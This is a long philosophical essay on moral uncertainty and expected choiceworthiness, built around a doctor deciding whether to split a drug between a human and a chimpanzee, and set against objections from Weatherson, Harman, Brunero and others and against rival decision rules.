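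This part of his argument will persuade only people who already find MEC plausible, because other rules also have the restricted principle as a special case. For example, someone who always chose the option most likely to be right would do A whenever she was certain that A was right, but she would never split the drug. The counterexamples favour expected choiceworthiness over that rule, because in them doing what is most likely to be right seems reckless. But an opponent of MEC could accept the counterexamples as objections to Broome and still look for a different replacement.

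Wedgwood's proposal does have an advantage over the account on which Susan's choice is rational because it serves a conscientious person's preferences. That account had trouble with a Susan who didn't care about morality. Wedgwood bases rationality on a person's beliefs about choiceworthiness, so even an indifferent Susan would be irrational if she didn't split the drug. In another paper, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximize "a certain kind of expected goodness" rather than expected utility, which measures preferences.

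### Brunero on rational akrasia

Some philosophers defend akrasia more directly and claim that acting against one's judgement can be rational. *Rational Akrasia* (Brunero 2013) discusses an example from Robert Audi. John believes in retribution and thinks he ought to keep his daughter at home on Saturday night because she talked on the phone when she should have been studying. When he is about to tell her, he realizes how upset she will be and lets her go with a stern rebuke. He doesn't change his mind about what he ought to do, and he may later criticize himself for being weak.

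Audi argues that John could be rational in letting his daughter go, even though he believes he ought to punish her. That belief doesn't fit with the rest of his outlook. Letting her go fits better with his other beliefs and with what he wants, which includes not hurting her or provoking her to rebel.

Brunero thinks this fails to show that John is rational. He understands rationality here as coherence among a person's attitudes. John may have good reasons for letting his daughter go, but they don't make his attitudes coherent. If I believe that I ought to take the day off but intend to go to the office, I am incoherent even if I should go to the office.

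John may be more coherent overall if he lets her go than if he punishes her. Brunero replies that one irrational response can be more rational than another. John also had the better alternative of no longer believing that he ought to punish her. Brunero compares him to a driver who has parked on a railway line with a train coming. The driver could safely go forward, but instead reverses over someone's dog and says that this was reasonable on balance because it avoided the train.

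Brunero's point about good reasons doesn't affect Susan, because her defence depends on her own credences and on how wrong she thinks each option would be on each view, not on reasons she has failed to notice. Those credences and judgments are among the attitudes her intention has to cohere with.

Susan also has no equivalent of the driver's safe way forward. Audi assumes that John's belief is irrational, so John should give it up. Susan's belief that splitting is wrong follows from the two views she takes seriously. To give it up, she would need some credence in another view, such as one on which chimpanzee welfare counts for half as much as human welfare. If she has grounds for taking such a view seriously, she should do so, and she will no longer be certain that splitting is wrong. Without such grounds, adopting the view just to make her choice look coherent would also be irrational.

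But one of Brunero's points does apply to Susan. Splitting the drug could be more rational than the alternatives without being rational. All three options may violate some requirement of rationality, with splitting the least bad. Someone who accepts the unrestricted enkratic principle could say this and still agree with all the calculations in favour of splitting. To show that Susan isn't irrational at all, her defenders need Wedgwood's claim that the principle doesn't hold in cases like hers.

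Brunero thinks akrasia can be rational in two other kinds of case. In one, a father called Jack admits that he has too little evidence for his belief that he ought to punish his daughter, but he knows he can't get rid of the belief before he has to decide. In the other, a person rationally believes that he ought to have an akratic combination of attitudes. Neither defence applies to Susan, because she has good evidence for her belief and nothing in her story suggests that she ought to be akratic.

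### Doing wrong instead of doing right

The accusation about Susan's character rests on a rule that Zimmerman accepts, that a morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Susan breaks this rule if she believes that splitting the drug is wrong, so MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule. They think it seems plausible because people confuse it with a weaker one, that a conscientious person never deliberately does something she believes to be wrong "rather than something one believes to be morally right".

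The two rules usually have the same implications, because someone who thinks an act is wrong usually thinks some alternative is right. Susan is an exception as long as she gives her two views equal credence. She believes that splitting the drug is wrong, but she doesn't believe that giving it all to Anne is right or that giving it all to Charlotte is right. She therefore obeys the weaker rule, which MacAskill and colleagues call uncontroversial, when she splits it.

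But it isn't clear that someone who follows MEC can always obey it. Suppose Susan becomes 97% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing.

| | Counts for nothing (97%) | Counts fully (3%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 | 97% |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 50.47 | 0% |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 3 | 3% |

Under MEC, Susan should still split the drug, by a margin of 0.47. She is certain that splitting it is wrong and 97% confident that giving Anne all of it is right. If 97% confidence is enough for belief, she does something she believes is wrong instead of something she believes is right, so MEC conflicts with the weaker rule as well as with Zimmerman's.

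How often this happens depends on how confident a person must be to count as believing something. If confidence above 90% is enough, Susan breaks the weaker rule when her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing is between 90% and about 98%. She also breaks it when that credence is between about 4% and 10%, because she then believes that giving Charlotte everything is right. If belief requires more than 98% confidence, she never breaks it.

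But setting the threshold at 98% only works for these particular numbers. Suppose a compromise is worse than the favoured option by s on the theory the agent thinks likely, and better by g on the other. The compromise then has higher expected choiceworthiness whenever her credence in the likely theory is below g/(g + s). In Susan's case s is 1 and g is 48, so the cutoff is 48/49, or about 98%. If half the vial brought Anne's welfare to 49.9 instead of 49, s would be 0.1 and g would be 48.9, and Susan should split the drug even if she were 99.5% confident that Charlotte didn't matter. Making s small enough compared with g produces a conflict for any threshold short of certainty.

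The same conflict can arise without a compromise. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent choosing between A and B. She has 80% credence in a theory on which A is right and B is a minor wrong, and 20% in another on which B is right and A is a major wrong. They think her choice should depend on how much more she cares about the major wrong. If the minor wrong counts as 1 and the major one as 50, B has an expected shortfall of 0.8 and A has one of 10, so she should do B. If 80% confidence is enough for belief, she does B while believing it is wrong, and their own conscientious agent breaks the rule they call uncontroversial.

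They could reply that believing something requires more than being confident of it. A person with one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery may be 99.9% sure that it will lose and still not believe outright that it will, which is why she doesn't throw it away. Similarly, a doctor who saves half the vial for Charlotte may not have settled whether Charlotte matters. This would make MEC compatible with the weaker rule, but the rule would then forbid very little, because whenever someone hedged against a possibility, her hedging would be evidence that she didn't really believe the possibility was false.

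They could also say that belief requires certainty. MEC then always satisfies the weaker rule, because an option that is certain to be right has a higher expected choiceworthiness than one that is certain to be wrong. This gives the same result as Wedgwood's restricted principle, and the rule then doesn't apply to someone who is 97% sure.

It seems better to accept that the weaker rule has exceptions. Splitting the drug at 97% confidence doesn't look unconscientious. Anne almost certainly loses 1 point of welfare for no reason, but the split saves a chimpanzee who has a 3% chance of mattering as much as she does. Susan's expected shortfall is 1.03 if she splits the drug and 1.5 if she gives Anne everything, so a person who cared about how wrong her acts were likely to be would still split it.

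### Almost certain wrongdoing

MacAskill and colleagues reject a similar principle elsewhere in their book. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson criticized it in unpublished work, where he formulated it as an assumption behind one of their arguments. Suppose a morally conscientious person is almost certain that A is wrong and almost certain that B is right. According to the principle, she would not do A if B was available. MacAskill and colleagues answer that they don't rely on the principle and that it is inconsistent with MEC.

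Susan's case at 97% confidence shows why MacAskill and colleagues would reject Gustafsson's principle, if 97% counts as almost certain. But that principle is the weaker rule with "believes" replaced by "is almost certain". They can reject the principle and keep the weaker rule only if people can be almost certain of something without believing it. They don't discuss whether this is possible, and without an account of belief that allows it, they should give up the weaker rule too.

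Another reason to reject Gustafsson's principle doesn't depend on MEC. He argues that people who follow the principle can end up choosing a dominated sequence of acts, meaning that another available sequence would have been better. For example, imagine 100 options arranged in a circle and 100 theories, each with 1% credence. Every theory ranks the options in clockwise order, but each starts from a different option. For any two neighbouring options, 99 theories prefer the one that comes first clockwise, and only the theory that starts from the other one disagrees.

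Suppose someone has one of these options and can repeatedly swap it for the one just before it, for a fee too small to affect any theory's ranking of the options. Each time, she is 99% sure that swapping is right and keeping what she has is wrong, so if she considers each choice separately, she swaps. After 100 swaps she has the option she started with and has paid 100 fees. According to every theory, she should have refused from the beginning. She could avoid this by planning ahead. If the theories share a unit, following MEC would also work, because each option then has a single expected value, and that value can't rise with every swap if she ends up with the option she started with.

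### Comparison with ordinary weakness of will

The formal principles leave out much of what people dislike about akrasia. John lets his daughter go because he can't bear to upset her. With more willpower, he would do what he thinks he ought to. Susan has no comparable desire to split the drug. More willpower wouldn't change her choice, because she isn't failing to carry out a decision. Information would help her, so she should be willing to pay a small amount for good moral advice. John already believes he knows what he ought to do, so advice that confirmed it would be of little use to him.

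John and Susan would also look back on their choices differently. John can blame himself for ignoring a judgement he had already made. If Susan learns afterwards that chimpanzee welfare counts fully, she may be sorry that she didn't give Charlotte all of the drug. But she won't think that she ignored her own judgement, and given the same evidence, she would split the drug again.

*Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* offers a possible explanation of what is wrong with akrasia. Plausibly, an akratic person must either believe something she shouldn't or fail to intend something she should. John makes at least one of these mistakes, since either he is wrong that he ought to punish his daughter or he should intend to. Judged by her evidence, Susan makes neither. She is right to believe that splitting the drug is wrong. Given the facts, she should intend to give Charlotte all of it, but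 not intending this is a failure only in the sense in which Jill fails by not prescribing the drug that would cure her patient completely.

Her choice also responds to her reasons in a way that John's may not. Under MEC, she would stop splitting the drug if she became confident enough of either view, or if half the vial helped Anne much less. John might let his daughter go no matter how sure he was that she deserved to be punished.

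We can use this difference to check whether someone is really hedging. Suppose another doctor accepts MEC and is 99% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, but is very fond of Charlotte. Splitting the drug then has an expected choiceworthiness of 49.49, compared with 50 for giving Anne all of it. If the doctor knows this and splits the drug anyway, she is akratic, even if she tells her colleagues that she is being cautious.

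Choosing the compromise is sometimes akratic, depending on what a person thinks she ought to do once she has taken her moral doubt into account. A doctor would be akratic if she was 97% confident that Anne should get everything, thought that she ought to act on the more probable view, and split the drug because she couldn't watch Charlotte die. A doctor who accepts MEC and gives her two views equal credence can split the drug without akrasia, but she would be akratic if she gave Anne the whole vial because she was afraid of what Anne's family would say, even though this option has a 50% chance of being right and splitting has none.

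## The objection that moral doubt should not steer action

The case for splitting the drug assumes that Susan's doubt about chimpanzees should affect what she does. Some philosophers deny this. They agree that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, because she doesn't know what the other two drugs will do to John. But Susan knows what the vial will do for Anne and Charlotte and is unsure only how much those effects matter morally. In their view, that kind of doubt gives her no reason to split the drug.

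Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is about to use an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but could contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak and, after studying the arguments, believes that eating it is permissible, but she isn't certain. In these stories, the bottle does contain sweetener and eating steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, while Martha may eat the steak. He admits that few people find this intuitive.

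He thinks people should act on the moral truth, not on whatever moral view they find most likely. Martha happens to have found the truth. On his view, Susan shouldn't split the drug. She should give all of it to Charlotte if chimpanzee welfare counts fully, and all of it to Anne if it counts for nothing.

One of his arguments concerns the rule that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certain to be permissible. Someone who was sure of this rule, and sure that tofu was permissible, could never be almost sure that steak was permissible too. The slightest doubt would make steak wrong under the rule, so she would have to be certain either that it was permissible or that it was wrong. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't affect Susan's compromise, because she has no option that is certain to be permissible, and "ought" has a different sense in MEC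 than in the theories MEC weighs.

### Harman's shooting range and driving lessons

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting today. She is 90% sure that the range is empty, but there may be a cleaner behind the targets. Harman agrees that she shouldn't shoot. In another case, a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to keep his promise, but after listening to a conservative speaker, he is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker hasn't changed the father's mind about any facts, such as how well women drive.

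Suppose breaking the promise would be wrong by 1, and teaching his daughter would be wrong by g if the speaker is right. Under MEC, the father should refuse to teach her if 0.1 × g is more than 0.9, that is, if g is more than 9. Harman thinks the father should teach her however large g is, and that she could reasonably resent him for refusing out of caution.

This case is a serious problem for MEC. Its defenders can say that the father has no good reason to give the speaker's view 10% credence, but even at 1%, under MEC he should refuse if g is more than 99. Susan's compromise doesn't depend on a small credence in an enormous wrong, so someone could agree with Harman about the father and still think Susan should split the drug. They would then need a principled way to limit how much a moral doubt can count.

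Harman's main argument is that if what people ought to do depended on their moral credences, a Mafia member certain that loyalty required him to kill innocent people would be doing what he ought, and so would be blameless. A defender of MEC could reply that its "ought" depends on only part of a person's state of mind, so someone who obeys it may still be to blame. Harman thinks such an "ought" would be uninteresting. We could similarly work out what a woman should believe about the age of the earth if she ignored the scientists and went by what her friend Tom told her, but nobody needs to know that. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, answers that rules for moral uncertainty specify what would count as people's best try at doing what they have reason to do. Susan needs to know what her best try would be because she has to do something with the vial.

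Harman also compares moral beliefs with beliefs about reasoning. Mary is convinced that a bad way of reasoning is good, but this doesn't mean she should accept its conclusions. George reasons well, but someone he respects has made him 10% confident that his method is bad. Harman finds it plausible that George should be less confident of his conclusion, though she suggests that action may differ from belief here. The comparison supports her argument about people who are certain of a false morality, since they resemble Mary, but Susan is more like George, whose doubt does seem to matter.

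Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, defends a similar position, arguing that people can in principle find out what morality requires, whereas they may have no way to find out some ordinary facts. But Susan has to act now. A nurse who isn't sure she has multiplied a dose correctly could also find the answer just by thinking, and she shouldn't inject a possibly fatal amount until she has checked.

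### Whether hedging is a fetish

Weatherson's main argument concerns motives. The philosopher Michael Smith wrote in 1994 that good people care directly about things like honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. He thought that someone whose only moral motive was to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be, would be making a fetish of morality. On this view, a good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, not because diving in is right. Weatherson argues that only a concern for morality as such could lead Martha to choose tofu. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and since eating steak is in fact permissible, she doesn't have to.

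The compromise seems even more open to this charge. Martha could at least appeal to a theory on which tofu is the right choice. Neither of Susan's theories gives her a reason to prefer splitting the drug to the option it ranks best. A critic could say that she is helping the patients only as a means of keeping her own expected wrongdoing low.

But Susan can care about both patients, in proportion to how confident she is that each matters. Sepielli (2016) argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that people can be moved directly by things they think may be morally important. Suppose Susan gives Anne's welfare full weight and Charlotte's half weight, because she is 50% confident that Charlotte's welfare counts. Each of the three options then gets the same score as it does under MEC, but Susan has reached those scores by thinking only about her patients, and she splits the drug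 because that saves both of them.

The same approach works for Jane, who is torn between funding births and preventing them. Her reasons for and against creating happy people cancel out, and she buys bed nets because she wants to save lives. Makins's 2025 proposal also avoids the charge of fetishism, because it relies on how much a person would desire each option if a given theory were true. Susan, for example, may simply want Charlotte to live if Charlotte matters.

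Sepielli points out that Smith himself says the strength of a person's moral motivation depends partly on how certain she is. Smith doesn't think being moved by an uncertain judgement is more fetishistic than being moved by a confident one. So Weatherson has to defend a stronger claim than the one he takes from Smith.

Weatherson does give an example in which a person's concern doesn't follow her credence. Annie values her relationship with her brother Jack. She gets evidence that makes it slightly more likely that he did something horrible, in which case the relationship would lose its value for her. She still values it as much as before, and this seems reasonable. But Annie's doubt is about a fact, so if her case showed that people may ignore their doubts, it would apply to factual doubts as well as moral ones. Her doubt is also very small. It would be surprising if her feelings didn't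 change at all when she thought Jack was as likely to be guilty as innocent, and Susan is that unsure about Charlotte.

A critic might suspect that Susan cares about rightness for its own sake, because her concern for Charlotte would double or disappear if she found out which view was true. MacAskill and colleagues would accept this but deny that it is a fault. They think a good person cares both about doing right and about what makes acts right. Someone who cared only about rightness would be missing something, but so would someone who learned that an act was wrong and felt no need to change what she cared about. They add that some of a moral fetishist's acts can be more rational than others, so even if the charge were true, there could still be something Susan rationally ought to do.

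They also argue that people sometimes have only an act's rightness to guide them. Suppose a person can press button A or button B. On one moral theory both acts are right, while on another A is right and B is wrong, and she doesn't know why. A conscientious person would press A. Harman could agree, however. In a similar case she discusses, an adviser whose moral views Betsy shares tells her that pressing a red button is probably required but has a 10% chance of being gravely wrong. Harman thinks Betsy shouldn't press it, because the advice is evidence that the button might, for example, kill someone. Her position allows people to be cautious when a moral doubt gives them evidence about the facts.

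### Concerns that Weatherson allows

Weatherson objects only to being guided by "thin" properties such as rightness and wrongness, which carry no specific information about what an act is like. "Thick" properties such as cowardice and free riding combine an evaluation with a description. He accepts that someone may reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly, even if it isn't, but he thinks such reasons are usually weak. For example, leaving the killing of animals to other people probably isn't cowardly, and it would be a minor vice if it were.

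Sepielli replies that there are thick properties other than virtues and vices, and some are very hard to outweigh. Martha might want to avoid anything tantamount to murder, for example. In Susan's case, even a weak reason could be enough. If she gave Anne everything, she might be callously abandoning a patient, and she can avoid this risk by leaving Anne only 1 point of welfare worse off.

Weatherson could say that whether letting Charlotte die is callous depends on whether Charlotte matters, so doubt about callousness is the same as the original moral doubt. But whether someone is a free rider also depends partly on what she owes other people. If the risk of free riding can be a reason, it is hard to see why the risk of callousness can't be.

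He also accepts that someone shouldn't eat meat if she thinks it is wrong to kill anything with a soul and that cows might have souls. So his advice to Susan depends on what she is unsure about. Suppose she was certain that chimpanzees matter as much as humans but thought there was a 50% chance that Charlotte was a lifelike robot with no welfare. Every number in her table would stay the same, but Weatherson and Harman could now agree that she should split the drug. In practice, people's doubts about animals are often partly about what animals feel and partly about how much those feelings matter. Someone who couldn't separate the two doubts wouldn't know how much she was allowed to hedge.

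### Doubt as an obstacle

In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks defends hedging while keeping the idea that good people respond to the reasons that make acts right. Obstacles can give people reasons they wouldn't otherwise have. If a corrupt representative is blocking a just law, voters have a reason to remove him or, if they can't, to look for another way to pass the law. Hicks thinks moral doubt is also an obstacle. People have a reason to resolve it or, if they can't, to work around it, so someone who hedges may be responding to a moral reason.

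Hicks admits that wanting to do the right thing can be disturbing. Anthony, wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun, says he just wants to do what is right. Fatima says the same when deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism. Anthony is disturbing because he seems willing to count anything as right, but Fatima has firm views about many clear cases and cares about fairness and her student. Susan is like Fatima, since she never doubts that Anne matters.

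As Hicks first presents it, though, this defence counts against the compromise. The agent's goal is to act permissibly, and the best strategy is the one most likely to achieve this. Giving either patient the whole vial has a 50% chance of being permissible, while splitting it has no chance. Hicks concedes in a note that this ranking gives the wrong answer in the miners case and that we need a better one. Susan could rank her options by their average shortfall, which is 1.5 for splitting and 25 for each of the others, but her goal would then be to avoid falling far short of what is right.

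### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is wrong because it steals from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds that he can't do it, and concludes that he is a bad boy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognize it as a moral reason. If a person can act well against a firm moral belief, it seems that someone who ignores a mere doubt needn't be acting badly.

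Field replies that we praise Huck for what moves him, not for ignoring his conscience. She imagines a cousin of Huck's, Tuck, who shares his beliefs but helps someone escape only to spite the owner. Tuck does the right thing but deserves no praise. She also describes Dmitri, a member of the Mafia who believes killing is wrong but sets out to murder an associate who has wronged his brother. In her view, Huck would have deserved even more praise if he had known he was right.

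Huck's case is still awkward for MEC. He has no doubt that he should turn Jim in, so doing that is appropriate under MEC. A defender of MEC has to say that Huck acted well by doing something inappropriate. This makes sense if "appropriate" only describes how an act fits a person's credences, but then an appropriate act can be terrible.

The example counts less against Susan's compromise. Huck helps someone whose interests count for too little in his moral beliefs, and Susan does much the same when she saves Charlotte. If his sympathy for Jim deserves praise, her concern for a chimpanzee who may not matter morally deserves some too.

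Another of Weatherson's examples is Hannibal, a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's, so she can't afford college. When he realizes that this was unjust, he should feel guilty, even though his attitudes were common at the time. By contrast, Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant where the food turns out to be bad, and she has no reason to feel guilty. This suggests that moral mistakes differ from factual ones. But Hannibal's mistake was being too sure of himself. If he had taken seriously the possibility that he owed his children equal treatment, he might have divided the money between them, as Susan divides the drug.

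### Field's matched cases

Field thinks the apparent difference between factual and moral doubt comes from comparing cases that differ in other ways. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to kill John, while Martha is about 90% sure that eating steak is permissible. A death is also much worse than wrongly eating one steak, and Martha has studied the question as carefully as anyone could expect.

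Eating steak seems more reckless when Field changes these details. In one version, Louise is inclined to think it is permissible but suspects herself of wishful thinking. In another, Nora is as confident as Martha but has never bothered to read the arguments. In a third, Martha is deciding whether to eat animal products for the rest of her life. People also often take small factual risks for pleasure. For example, Amber drives to an art gallery even though she might kill someone on the way, and most of us think it is permissible for her to do so.

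The numbers in Field's table for Martha favor steak more strongly than the argument needs. Steak gives her 20 units of pleasure and tofu gives her 5, and if eating meat is wrong, the steak has a moral value of −10. If we can add pleasure and moral value together, steak scores 10 even when it is wrong and tofu still scores 5, so Martha isn't taking a gamble. Amber is taking one, but it is reasonable. She gains 100 units of pleasure by going out instead of staying at home, and harming someone would subtract 1,000, so driving is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 10%.

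These comparisons show that Martha's dinner is poor evidence of a difference between moral and factual doubt. To show there is no difference, Field needs cases of moral doubt that match Jill's. The two cases are Bill's vote, where the safe choice is a party that does little good or harm, and Tanishka's decision about amputation, where the safe choice is psychiatric therapy.

Neither Bill's case nor Tanishka's closely matches Jill's. Jill's safe drug has most of the value of a cure, while Field describes the safe option in the other two cases as neither good nor bad. Some of Bill's doubt may also be factual, because he is drawn to equality partly by the idea that it can make disadvantaged people happier, and Weatherson could allow him to be cautious about that. Tanishka is certain that autonomy and avoiding harm both matter, and is unsure only which matters more here. She can weigh them without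 caring about rightness as such, so someone could agree that she should choose therapy and still accept the fetishism argument.

The case of Susan and the lifelike robot is a better test because the probabilities, stakes and options are the same whether she is unsure what Charlotte is or how much Charlotte matters. Most people who would split the drug in one version would probably split it in the other. Weatherson can still insist that the difference between factual and moral doubt matters, but he needs an argument for this, and the fetishism charge is weak if Susan is thinking about her patients in both versions.

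Field also considers the worry that moral caution would prevent moral progress. If people had to play it safe whenever their community disagreed with them, the civil rights campaigner Rosa Parks would have been reckless. Field answers that the opinions of a biased community are poor evidence, so Parks could be justifiably confident. MEC also doesn't always favour convention. Under MEC, Susan should give half the drug to a chimpanzee, and all of it once she is about 96% sure that chimpanzee welfare counts fully.

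### Doubts about one's own welfare

Weatherson supports his view with cases in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. Bob is almost sure that his welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but a colleague he respects thinks it consists of love and the appreciation of beauty. Visual art doesn't move Bob, and he has learned all he can from it. He could easily stop at a gallery on his way home, but he doesn't. Bob's friend Bruce, who is also in doubt, would enjoy the gallery a little less than playing video games with friends. Bruce gives some credence to John Stuart Mill's view that higher pleasures are worth more, but he plays the games.

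Weatherson thinks both men are rational. He agrees that it is irrational to risk the things that make up your welfare for no gain, but denies that the same is true of everything that might be part of it. Bruce's only possible motive for going to the gallery would be concern for his welfare as such, which Weatherson finds strange. He argues that if people needn't hedge about their own welfare, they needn't hedge about morality either.

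Bob's case is a weak test, because even someone who hedges might go straight home. If the detour would make him worse off by 0.1 and he is 1% confident that the visit is worth 5, the visit's expected benefit is only 0.05. Also, a person to whom art means nothing probably cannot appreciate it. If so, Bob would gain nothing from the visit even if his colleague was right.

The opposite conclusion seems better when the stakes are high. Suppose Charlie can spend the rest of his life in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give him wonderful experiences but cut him off from everyone he knows. He is 60% confident that only experiences matter.

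| | Only experiences matter (60%) | Real relationships matter too (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Stay out | 80 | 80 | 80 |

It would be foolish for Charlie to enter, even if only experiences matter. He can stay out because he cares about his friends, without any strange concern for welfare as such. Rebecca doesn't need that concern either when she chooses between a life of pleasure, a life of self-realization and a life with nearly as much of each. The mixed life is not the best on either of her views, but choosing it seems sensible. Anyone who agrees has a prudential example that supports Susan's compromise.

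### Unfinished arguments

Weatherson says he has no fully satisfying answer to three objections. One is that people sometimes make great sacrifices because they believe doing so is right, and we admire them for it. He has to say that something else moves them, such as justice or a value they can't put into words. Another is that there is a tension in his position on the nature of morality. He treats moral truths as more important than anyone's reasonable beliefs about them, yet he also thinks that doubts about them work quite differently from doubts about facts. He believes this is consistent on some theories of what moral claims are, but he doesn't know how to reconcile it with the view that they describe objective facts.

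The objection that matters most for Susan is about moral inquiry. Weatherson agrees that thinking about morality is worthwhile, and describes it as an attempt to organize and reconcile our values. Sepielli responds that being unsure can itself be a reason to think harder. If scientists disagree about a nutrient's health effects, even those who are already right have a reason to do more research. Similarly, it seems Susan should pay $5 for her future self's advice because she is in doubt. But if her doubt is irrelevant, she should just give the vial to the right patient and keep the money.

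Sepielli also asks what someone in doubt should do instead of hedging. If she knows she is unsure, she can follow a rule for uncertainty or take what he calls a "leap of faith". He doesn't see why a leap would show better motives. Even if hedging did involve a bad motive, that wouldn't make it the wrong thing to do.

Weatherson responds to this demand for guidance by arguing that people can also be unsure which rule for handling uncertainty to follow. He imagines someone with some credence in each of three theories. Under each theory, an option is permissible if it scores 0 or more.

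| | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| Option C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| Option D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

His paper gives the expected value of D as −2, but this doesn't affect the ranking. Under one rule she should choose B, which is most likely to be permissible, and under MEC she should choose D. She can't decide between the rules, so she chooses C because neither ranks it last. Weatherson concludes that under every theory, people are eventually judged by a standard they might reject, and that it would be better to use a standard concerned with what is really valuable.

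His example shows that a rule can't settle every doubt, including doubts about the rule itself. But a person who is unsure about MEC may still be better off using it than having no rule, and C is a poor way to hedge between the two rules. C is only 10 percentage points less likely to be permissible than B, but its expected value is 6 points lower than D's. Whether C is a reasonable compromise depends on how bad it is to break each rule.

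## Decision rules that refuse the compromise, and what refusing costs

Someone can agree that Susan's moral doubt should affect what she does with the drug and still think she shouldn't split it. MEC is only one way to account for that doubt, and under several rival rules she should give the whole vial to one patient.

Under My Favourite Theory, you choose an option permitted by the theory you have most credence in. If Susan is 51% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, then under this rule she should give Anne everything and let Charlotte die. If her confidence falls to 49%, she should let Anne die instead. Under My Favourite Option, you choose the option most likely to be right. The split ranks last because it has no chance of being right. The two rules agree whenever there are only two theories and each permits a single option.

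The Borda rule comes from voting theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of available options that the theory ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. The rule weights each score by one's credence in the theory and selects the option with the highest total. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, giving everything to Anne scores 2, splitting scores 0 and giving everything to Charlotte scores −2. If it counts fully, the scores for the two extreme options swap and splitting still scores 0. The rule therefore selects the extreme option that the more probable theory favours, and at equal credence all three options tie.

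MacAskill and colleagues recommend this rule only for theories that rank options without measuring the distances between them, so they wouldn't use it for Susan. They discuss a tie with exactly this pattern and accept that some people will prefer the middle option. They reply that this preference would be a kind of risk aversion, which plain MEC doesn't have either.

The Borda rule rejects the split partly because of what Susan's other options are. Suppose she could also pour the drug away, which is worth 0 on both views. Splitting would then get a Borda score of 1 on both views, and it would be the only winner if her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing were between 40% and 50%. It is strange that adding an option nobody would choose could change which option wins.

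Two other rules favour the compromise. One of them, variance normalization, rescales the theories so that each theory's values for the options have the same variance (average squared distance from their mean), and then applies MEC. MacAskill and colleagues propose it for theories that measure distances between options but share no unit, because they think it gives each theory "equal say". Susan's two views already have almost the same variance, so rescaling changes little and she should split the drug. But adding an irrelevant option can change this rule's result too. If she were 97% confident that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, she should split the drug when choosing among the original three options, but give it all to Anne if she could also pour it away.

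Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Splitting falls short by at most 2, while each alternative could fall short by 50. The rule doesn't take credences into account, so under it Susan should split the drug even if she is almost certain that Charlotte doesn't matter.

The table gives each rule's verdict at three levels of confidence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing.

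| Rule | 50% | 60% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | Split | Split | All to Anne |
| My Favourite Theory | Either extreme | All to Anne | All to Anne |
| My Favourite Option | Either extreme | All to Anne | All to Anne |
| Borda rule | All three tie | All to Anne | All to Anne |
| Variance normalization | Split | Split | All to Anne |
| Minimax regret | Split | Split | Split |

MacAskill and colleagues treat Susan's case as a counterexample to My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, because under either rule she would risk a grave wrong to avoid a slight one. The case won't persuade someone who doubts that she should split the drug.

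### The case for following one theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in a 2014 paper. One advantage of the rule is that it doesn't require comparing moral stakes across theories. A person who finds Kantianism most plausible only has to know what Kantianism permits, not whether a broken promise matters more to a Kantian than a lost life does to a utilitarian.

They also argued that the rule makes people's choices consistent over time. If someone always follows the same theory, nobody can lead her through a circle of paid swaps unless that theory allows it. My Favourite Option lacks this advantage, because a person who followed it would make every paid swap in the circle of 100 options.

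Ties between theories need special treatment. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he is allowed to follow either view whenever he likes, he is also allowed to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore added the condition that when several theories tie for the highest credence, a person should follow one that she hasn't violated more recently than the others. If Susan had equal credence in her two views and gave Anne the whole vial, she would have to favour the human patient again the next time.

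### How many theories there are

A harder problem for My Favourite Theory is how to count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. She then learns that there are two slightly different kinds of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 30%. Both require her to kill the one, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, so she should refuse.

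Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as the same only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object that this would leave people with tiny credences in very many theories. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more those benefits matter, so her 98% is split evenly among 98 versions of prioritarianism. Utilitarianism, at 2%, is therefore her favourite theory, and it favours an unequal distribution in the choice she faces, even though all 98 versions of prioritarianism favour an equal one.

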